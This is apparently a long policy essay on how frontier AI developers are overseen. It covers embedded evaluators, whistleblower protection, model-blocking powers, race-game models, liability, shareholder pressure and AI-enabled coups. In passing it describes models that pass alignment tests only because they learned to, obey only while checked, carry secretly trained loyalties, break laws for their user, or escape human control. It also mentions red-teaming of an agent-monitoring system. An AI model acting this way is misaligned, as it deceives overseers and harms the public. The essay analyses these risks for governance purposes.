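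Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that, beyond testing a finished model, embedded evaluators should be able to observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to use it, and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. This matters a great deal for internal deployment, which outsiders otherwise hardly see.

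METR's main power is to publish. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Anthropic cannot veto a publication, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Bank examiners are in almost the opposite position, because they can force a bank to act but must keep most of what they find secret.

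For its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had accepted broader terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic used these terms to withhold most of the key evidence, though METR could share its overall conclusions freely. In late November a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. On 4 December White (2026), the head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to hand over the full report or the missing information. In the letter, White accepts that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off.

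Anthropic has a serious reason for the secrecy, because a detailed account could help other developers speed up AI research. But bank regulators have a legal right to see everything, including trade secrets, and a legal duty not to reveal what they see. An AI regulator with the same right and duty could have read the unredacted report without publishing it.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared 16 weeks later, on 5 November. METR could publish its disagreement but had no power to make Anthropic act as if the models had crossed the threshold.

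In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too little independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

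The complaint about authority is right, since Anthropic invited METR in and can withdraw the invitation. The complaint about staff is also hard to dismiss, since Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The complaint about independence is weaker than it looks. METR took no payment from Anthropic for that study, apart from free use of its models, and has publicly contradicted the company more than once. Friendships might still affect which questions METR asks, and that would be much harder to notice.

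Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A compulsory levy on all frontier developers, like the fees that nuclear plants pay, would keep the evaluator funded after an unwelcome finding. The levy would work best if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator.

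Better funding would not give the evaluators a standard to apply. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, and a nuclear inspector can compare a pump's performance with the plant's licence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test might only mean that training taught the model to pass it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts about the science. If so, embedded evaluators are for now closer to researchers than to auditors, and their evidence, which Anthropic redacted, matters more than their verdict because other experts need to check the reasoning.

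Inviting outsiders in can still change what a company does. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, found gaps in how OpenAI monitored AI agents inside the company. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

### Employees who speak up

Evaluators cannot attend every meeting, and employees often notice problems first. On the day of the accord, Basu recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

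American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter by current and former AI company employees, said that many of the risks they worried about broke no law. California's SB 53 partly closes this gap by protecting certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that a developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also voids contracts that would stop them from reporting. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform their directors about the reports at least quarterly.

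The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while working on something else may have no protection. An embedded evaluator from METR probably has none either, because METR is the employer. American nuclear law also protects contractors' staff, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would do the same for AI nationwide.

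Whistleblower protection solves only the reporting problem. An employee can tell California's attorney general that a model is dangerous without losing their job, but SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines, not halt the model.

### Who can block a model

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that sets up government testing of the most advanced models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of early access. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days. Participation is voluntary, so testers can warn a company but cannot make it delay a release. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) that "voluntary frameworks are not enough."

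A deadline protects companies from officials who never reach a decision, but 30 days is short. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic on one question and remained very uncertain about the answer. If the testers run out of time, the company can release the model. American merger law handles this better, because the usual 30-day wait before a large merger gets longer if the authorities ask for more information. The details of the AI scheme are also confidential, and in September the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them.

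Amodei had made a much stronger proposal in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify before they carry passengers and can ground afterwards. Models above a compute threshold would have to pass tests by a qualified third party for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block only models that posed unacceptable risks in those areas. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

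The FAA's record gives mixed support for private testing. The agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the rest three days after the second crash, by which time most other countries had already done so. Private AI testers that compete for developers' business could also be tempted to be lenient, as the Office of Thrift Supervision was with the lenders whose fees funded it. Having the government assign a tester to each model would remove much of that temptation.

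A release test also comes late if the aim is to prevent an intelligence explosion, because a company may already have used the model in its own research for months. Amodei's June proposal includes tests for automated research, but its blocking power applies to deployment. Unless the law counted internal use as deployment, a company could withdraw the model from sale and keep using it internally. Amodei's November principles partly address this by adding embedded evaluators and a waiting period.

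In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

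### The June withdrawal

By then, a government order had already led Anthropic to take two models offline without a court hearing. On Friday 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the government told the company to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic took both models offline the same day, having released Fable 5 widely that week. Mythos 5, the more capable model, had been available only to a few users because of fears about cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, adds that Anthropic disabled the models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. The company probably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

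The government's authority came from export controls, so it needed no new AI law. American rules count sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even if both people are in the United States. Anthropic said the directive did not specify the security concern. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

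The Trump administration had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, 19 days after the directive. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns, and CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* describes the decision as the end of a weeks-long dispute. Going to court might not have helped Anthropic much. If the directive relied on the main export control law, passed in 2018, Congress had exempted that law from the statute companies normally use to challenge government agencies.

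| Scheme | Who tests | Who can stop the model | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | The government, for up to 30 days | Nobody but the developer | Not applicable |
| Amodei's June proposal | An agency or authorised private testers | The government | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas |
| October draft bill | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |
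| Export directive of 12 June | Nobody, as far as the public knows | The government, within hours | No specific concern, by Anthropic's account |

The June directive and the October draft err in opposite directions. Suppose a court needs 60 days to decide whether a model is dangerous. Requiring the government to win first would leave a dangerous model in use during that time, while letting the order take effect first would deprive customers of a safe one. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm a dangerous model would do in those 60 days, and C the loss from withdrawing a safe one. The expected loss is pH from waiting and (1−p)C from stopping, so stopping first is better when p is greater than C/(C+H). If H is 99 times C, the threshold is 1%. An official who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% would then be right to stop the model, but could hardly tell a judge that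 catastrophe was imminent.

However, C includes the risk of abuse as well as lost sales. A government that can switch off a company's best product without giving reasons can use that power against companies it dislikes, and outsiders could not have told in June whether it was doing so. Emergency orders in banking are a good model for a compromise. A stop could take effect at once and lapse after, say, ten days unless the government published its reasons, as far as security allowed, and a court extended it. The government would have to show the court that the evidence justified a temporary stop, which is much easier than showing that catastrophe was imminent.

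### Who writes the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks had criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture. The usual argument is that a leading company can afford auditors, embedded teams and lawyers while a start-up cannot, so the leader gains from rules that look like a burden on it. Desai also warns against audits so expensive that smaller firms cannot take part.

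Amodei's June proposal partly answers this by requiring tests only above a compute threshold that most start-ups would never reach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says Anthropic has supported regulation even when critics accused it of regulatory capture, but a company seeking an advantage would also have persisted. Anthropic's decision to let METR in before any law made its rivals do the same is stronger evidence against that motive.

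Sacks seems to prefer that companies police themselves. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who says objections from Sacks and others delayed the executive order when it still called for 90 days.

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, objects to that alternative in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and talking of a $30 trillion market. Karpf thinks these commercial interests matter even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

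The October draft weakens Amodei's possible reply that he wants binding laws and called the accord only a start. Anthropic had asked in June for government power to block models, but four months later it was circulating a bill that would have made that power very hard to use. The withdrawal in between gave Anthropic an honest reason to want judges involved, but it did not require a standard as high as imminent catastrophe, or evaluators without licences.

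Companies will have to help write the rules because they know most about the technology, but they don't have to choose their inspectors, pay them directly or decide what the inspectors may reveal. Taking those roles away from companies would answer much of Karpf's objection. It would also answer some of Sacks's, provided the levy rose with a company's spending on frontier research, so that the leading companies paid most of it.

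## Incentives for developers to be careful

Inspectors and officials have to work against a company for as long as it profits from taking risks. Changing what it profits from would make their job easier, but that requires knowing why developers take risks they themselves fear. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei, who runs a company that builds AI, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

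### A race that both sides would rather not run

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, explain this behaviour with a small piece of game theory. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system, and three quantities describe the race:

- **Capability (c)** is how fast a team could build the system if it took no precautions.
- **Safety level (s)** runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete safety. It is also the probability that the winner's system works without causing a disaster.
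- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds another's winning, from 0 if it is indifferent to 1 if that would be as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability c minus its safety level s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

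Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake only by accepting a level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. By staying behind it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can be as careful as Δ/e without losing its place. Its safety level is therefore the smaller of 1 and Δ/e. With a lead of 0.1, this gives:

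| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Payoffs to leader and rival | Their payoffs if the leader won with full safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 and 0.4 | 1 and 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 1 and 0.9 | 1 and 0.9 |

At an enmity of 0.5, full safety would make both teams five times better off, but they cannot reach it by acting separately, even though both understand the danger perfectly. If the leader were completely safe, the rival could overtake it at a safety level just under 0.9 and raise its own expected payoff from 0.5 to nearly 0.9. The leader would then cut its own safety to get back in front. The cuts stop only when the leader's safety reaches 0.2, where the rival no longer gains anything by overtaking.

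Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 0.5, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. By their formulas, the risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if both know everything. A third team would raise that last figure to 75%. A team that knows nobody's capability improves its odds of winning only slightly with each cut in safety, whereas a team that knows a rival is just behind it also knows that a small cut could decide the race.

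Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called the competition between AI developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He thinks the race is bad, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model it is safer when developers don't know how far along their rivals are. Reporting how fast developers are progressing could therefore make the race more dangerous. Rivals can use METR's published estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, to see how much they have to catch up. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and real companies would need information about each other to make an agreement and check that it is being kept. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. It may be best for developers to report their capabilities confidentially to a regulator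 and publish their safety practices.

The model is very simple. It has a single finish line, every team has the same level of enmity, no team shares safety research, and carelessness does a team no harm before the finish. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a later model with many rounds, a team that skips precautions moves faster but may suffer its own setback and lose what it has gained. The Hugging Face hack was a mild example of such a setback, since OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in response. Real developers therefore have some reasons to be careful that the simpler model leaves out.

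Enmity also depends on what people believe the winner would gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race to highly capable AI would completely dominate the losers. If developers came to share that doubt, losing would matter less to them and they could be more careful, even if nothing else changed.

### What different payments would do to the race

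The same reasoning can be extended to show the effects of various payments. The table starts from a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5 and gives the highest safety level in each case at which the rival gains nothing by overtaking.

| Change to the race | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 80% |
| Whoever causes a disaster pays damages worth half the prize | 0.65 | 35% |
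| The winner gives half the prize to causes that both teams value nine-tenths as much as their own profit | 0.38 | 62% |
| Grants halve the speed that precautions cost | 0.40 | 60% |
| A safe winner gets a bonus worth half the prize | 0.15 | 85% |
| Both teams get that bonus if there is no disaster | 0.30 | 70% |

The exact figures mean little, but the differences between them are informative. Damages help most because only the team that causes the disaster pays them. A bonus for winning safely makes things worse, since it gives the rival more to lose by coming second. But damages only work if someone can collect them, and in the model a disaster leaves the team unable to pay.

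### Liability

Under ordinary American tort law, a company usually has to compensate a victim for harm only if the victim proves that it failed to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks this is too weak for AI. His paper *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes making developers liable even if nobody can prove negligence, and letting courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, much more freely.

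The punitive damages are meant for risks so large that no company could pay for the harm afterwards. Weil would charge for those risks after a near miss, a smaller accident caused by the same carelessness. The Hugging Face hack is a natural candidate for such damages, and NPR has reported that California is suing OpenAI over it. Compensatory damages alone would cover little more than Hugging Face's own losses, not the much larger danger Amodei saw in the hack.

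The simplest form of the rule sets the award at pH/q, where p is the probability that the conduct causes a catastrophe, H is the harm the catastrophe would do, and q is the probability that the conduct leads to a near miss over which someone can sue. Suppose a developer takes a 1-in-10,000 risk of doing $100 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. If such conduct leads to a near miss half the time, the award should be $20 billion. Anthropic could pay that, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If such conduct leads to a near miss only one time in a hundred, the award should be $1 trillion, which Anthropic could not pay.

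The developer's shareholders bear the cost of a catastrophe up to the value of the company, and the victims bear the rest. A company worth $2 trillion loses no more from a $200 trillion catastrophe than from a $2 trillion one. In practice it could pay even less, because its shares would collapse after the accident. The near-miss rule avoids this problem by charging the developer before a catastrophe happens. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that part of the money could go to a fund for AI safety.

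But this method depends on near misses happening first, and Weil concedes in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, that it has trouble with catastrophes that give no warning, such as one caused by a model that behaved well until nobody could stop it. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large ones. Weil proposes reducing the punitive award where the best way of preventing the small accident would not also help prevent the catastrophe. That seems right in principle, but a jury would have to judge how two risks are related when researchers disagree about the size of either.

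Liability also can't easily address the harm that racing causes. Weil accepts that courts should not hold a developer responsible when its release makes rivals hurry and one of them then causes a disaster. A lawsuit that takes three years would also outlast an intelligence explosion, so developers have to be deterred by the damages they expect to pay. Weil therefore wants legislatures to announce the rules beforehand.

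People disagree about how much to rely on tort law to make developers careful. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues against three scholars who see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until there is regulation. Amodei wants any AI law to leave existing liability intact, but he would keep it based on fault and thinks it is insufficient alone. Weil has a good case for ordinary accidents, since courts already exist and a company usually knows more than a regulator about how to prevent them. But the scholars who also want regulation are surely right when the risk is losing human control.

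### Compulsory insurance

Under mandatory insurance, a developer would have to pay a premium before training or deploying a model, and the insurer would compensate victims up to a limit. In Weil's version, outlined in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the required cover would rise with the model's potentially dangerous capabilities. The developer would pass some of the cost on to customers. If careless developers pay higher premiums, insurance affects the race much as damages do, and the insurer has its own reason to inspect them.

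Nuclear power shows how much liability insurance can cover. Each American plant must carry $500 million of private insurance, and the owners of all the reactors share larger losses, but total liability is capped at about $16 billion. The Fukushima accident has cost Japan roughly ten times that amount.

The shortfall could be far larger for AI. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could not cover a catastrophic incident. Insurers also have no reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Without a history of accidents to learn from, they might charge careful and careless developers much the same, in which case premiums would raise developers' costs without making anyone safer.

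### Sharing the winnings

A windfall clause is a developer's promise to give away a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added one to Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, effective enmity becomes

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

where d measures how little the teams value the donations. It is 0 if a donation is as good to them as their own profit, and 1 if it is worthless.

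With d at 0.1, a pledge of about 82% would reduce an enmity of 0.5 to 0.1, so a leader with a lead of 0.1 could be completely safe. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.92, even after giving away most of its winnings, because it would no longer face an 80% chance of disaster. The rival's expected payoff would rise from 0.1 to 0.83. But if d is 1, a pledge of any size leaves enmity unchanged. The pledge therefore works only if developers care where the money goes, which is an argument for letting them help choose the causes.

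Only the company that wins the race bears the cost of the clause. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had joined, so that companies wouldn't wait for others to sign first. Bova and colleagues found that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. Companies are often more willing to join when they know more about one another's capabilities, although that knowledge usually makes the race itself less safe. However, a single company that refuses to join can keep the clause from ever taking effect.

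Unlike damages, a windfall payment comes due after a developer succeeds, when courts still exist. But the winner could be powerful enough to ignore the courts. Developers may also drop the promise to pay long before then. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest to go to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

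### Paying for safety work

Governments and donors can also pay for the kinds of AI they want. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* lists several ways to do so. A grant covers costs in advance and could take the form of compute. A prize rewards a result already achieved. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a future product at an agreed price if it meets a stated standard. Forethought proposes using these to speed up AI for forecasting, policy advice and negotiation, so that people have help with fast change before more dangerous systems arrive.

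In a race between developers, a large reward for the first company to build a safe superintelligence would be a mistake, because it would make coming second worse. Taxpayers or donors, who bear the cost of these incentives, would do much better to fund safety methods that any developer can produce and every developer can use.

The difficulty with a purchase commitment is writing the standard a product must meet, because nobody has a test for alignment as good as the tests for vaccines. When five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in 2009, doctors already knew how to test whether such a vaccine worked.

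Grants of compute for safety research don't need a finished test. Gan's economic model supports them, since extra compute for safety research greatly reduced the risk in that model. But a developer that receives free compute for safety may move its own compute from safety to capabilities research. To detect this, the funder would need to see how the developer divided its compute before and after the grant.

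None of these payments depends on a court surviving a disaster, but a fixed sum does not grow with the possible harm. It can also be small compared with a company's other spending. A $1 billion prize would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's spending commitments.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks the market already rewards careful developers. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company adopts a responsible practice, and competition for staff and customers makes its rivals copy it. Many people joined Anthropic because of such a practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and he finds that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

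If good researchers prefer careful companies, hiring them makes up for some of the speed lost to precautions, as grants do in the table. There is some evidence that others copy a company's precautions. Weeks after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, the White House Accord called for outside assessment across the industry. But Amodei's evidence on hiring is his own recollection, and competition can also lead companies to take fewer precautions, as when OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their safety frameworks with less careful rivals in mind.

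Amodei accepts that leading makes the race to the top work better but also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's lead pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei agrees that a company in second place can also get others to improve, so it is not clear why Anthropic has to lead. Mowshowitz likes the hiring story but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

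The race model partly supports each of them. A careful company that is far ahead can take precautions without losing its lead, and doubling that lead doubles the safety level it can choose, up to the maximum of 1. In a close race, a careful company adds another competitor, which raises the risk. Former OpenAI employees added a competitor when they founded Anthropic in 2021. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Mowshowitz's description seems closer to the present situation.

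Customers do not always reward restraint either. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still in court. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could make other customers delay purchases or avoid its products.

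The hiring mechanism also depends on recruits trusting the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". If such researchers stop applying, rivals will have less reason to copy what used to attract them.

### Shareholders and long-term contracts

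Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion and a further $26 billion privately. Its closing price that day valued the company at about $1.76 trillion. Much of that value depends on what investors expect Anthropic to earn from better AI models, so its owners would now lose a lot of money if it fell behind a rival, which corresponds to higher enmity in the model.

Outside shareholders cannot simply order Anthropic to develop AI faster. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance their interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic chooses most of the company's directors. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and they can dissolve the trust if all seven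 agree and a majority of the voting shareholders approves.

The pressure is more likely to come from inside the company. By NPR's figures, Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion of its shares, an average of nearly $44 million each, though the holdings are surely very uneven. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trust in a dispute over whether to hold back a model. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure.

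Investors have not punished caution so far. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after Amodei announced the six-week training delay. This is weak evidence that investors will tolerate delays, because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough against encryption were circulating at the same time. Part of the news may also have been old, since the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect a model from theft, according to *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026). And a year's pause would test investors' tolerance much more than a six-week delay.

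Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as a plan to automate AI research and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also took it to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. That reading was too pessimistic, at least about small steps, because a month later the company adopted its training delay and 14-day waiting period on its own.

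Anthropic's spending commitments may matter more than its share price. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts them at $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter. Even with the money from the share sales, Anthropic's cash, investments and available credit would cover less than a third of the commitments. It therefore needs its revenue to keep growing fast while competition pushes prices down. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

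Long-term compute contracts are sensible, since Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term deals. But they make a long pause harder to afford, because bills can fall due whether or not the developer has a new model to sell. They also weaken liability, since suppliers would compete with victims for whatever a failed company had left. Developers could limit the problem by negotiating the right to postpone deliveries or resell compute if they or a regulator halt a model. That right would be easier to obtain before signing than during an emergency.

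## Keeping control of powerful AI divided among people and institutions

Laws, inspectors and boards can restrain a powerful person only if other people refuse to help that person ignore them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting. Refusal does not always work, however. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese government replaced him and the army opened fire. Still, anyone planning to seize power has to worry about how many people will refuse to help.

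AI that replaces soldiers, officials and engineers would remove that worry. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) adds that an institution fails if its staff walk out, and that employees who follow an illegal order may still tell the public about it. The leader of a fully automated institution would face neither risk.

Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 officers, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is 12%. If copies of one AI model with the same 10% chance of refusing replace the officers, the copies will probably all decide alike, so the chance that they all comply is about 90%. Buying models from three developers would lower that to 73%, but only if the models decided independently.

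Real officers influence one another, so the human check is weaker than this suggests. Copying can also be useful. If the model refused unlawful orders 99% of the time, the order would succeed only 1% of the time, much less often than with the 20 officers. Automation could therefore make refusal a much weaker or much stronger check, depending on how developers train the model and whose instructions it accepts.

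### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power and proposes safeguards against each.

| Route | How it would work | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys every order | AI that refuses unlawful orders; no single person in command of enough military AI for a coup |
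| Hidden loyalties | Someone at a developer secretly trains a model to serve them, and the government or army then adopts it | Published rules for how models behave; audits; shared authority over training |
| Exclusive access | A small group has far better AI than anyone else for planning, hacking and persuasion | Access to strong AI for legislatures, courts and citizens |

An intelligence explosion would make all of these easier. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. If progress sped up tenfold, a developer's two-month lead over its rivals would be worth 20 months of progress at today's pace. AI that does AI research could also pass a hidden loyalty to its successors, with fewer people around to notice.

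### AI that refuses unlawful orders

American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a less clearly defined right to do so. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building something similar into AI agents, meaning systems that can do tasks on a computer as well as a human expert. A law-following AI serves its user loyally but refuses to break the law. An "AI henchman", by contrast, breaks the law whenever that serves its user. It would still obey most laws most of the time, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but only to keep its user out of trouble.

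The difference matters most in government, where people often cannot get compensation. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who will go blind without daily medicine. The warden forges a doctor's note that stops the treatment, to punish the prisoner for a rude remark. If the warden were human, the prisoner could sue under federal civil rights law, and the state would probably cover the damages. But that law applies only to a "person", so the prisoner could not sue an AI warden. If the state is also immune from lawsuits and the forged note fooled the medical staff, nobody is liable.

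They therefore want the government to test AI agents before giving them sensitive jobs, and to use only agents that reach a minimum score. Courts could also cancel a lawless agent's orders, as they already cancel unlawful decisions by federal agencies. A more ambitious proposal is for the government to run its agents on chips that accept only certified agents.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) supports imposing legal duties on AI systems that are not legal persons by analogy with Spanish law, which already recognises certain entities without legal personality. Testing whether a model obeys the law is a harder problem than its legal status, because a model that recognises a test might obey only while someone is checking.

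Leaders can also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without it. AI officials that just followed the law would have carried out those laws. Training AI to follow moral principles as well would help, but someone has to choose the principles. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give this as a reason to prefer the law, which democracies enact openly and which has courts to settle disagreements. A reasonable compromise would be to rely mainly on the law and add a very short list of acts, such as firing on peaceful protesters, that a model refuses whatever the law says.

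Perfect obedience to the law would also cause problems. Participants at the workshop pointed out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Automatic enforcement of privacy law could also apply rules more strictly than legislators intended. These problems are a good reason to start with the most important parts of constitutional and criminal law, which O'Keefe and colleagues emphasize.

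### An order of disputed legality

Suppose AI does most of the work of an American agency that pays disability benefits. Ten days before an election, the head of the agency orders the AI to stop paying 200,000 people in one state, citing evidence of fraud. The law normally requires the agency to notify each person first, but the agency head and the president's lawyers say an emergency clause removes this requirement. The AI estimates a 70% chance that a court would find the order unlawful.

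| Who decides | What happens to the payments | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, using its own reading of the law | They continue if it finds the order unlawful | An eccentric reading could spread to every agency at once |
| The AI, predicting what a court would rule | They continue | Many rules that bind the executive never reach a court |
| The president's lawyers | They stop | The side giving the order also judges it |
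| A single judge | It depends on the judge | One person's views could bind every government AI |
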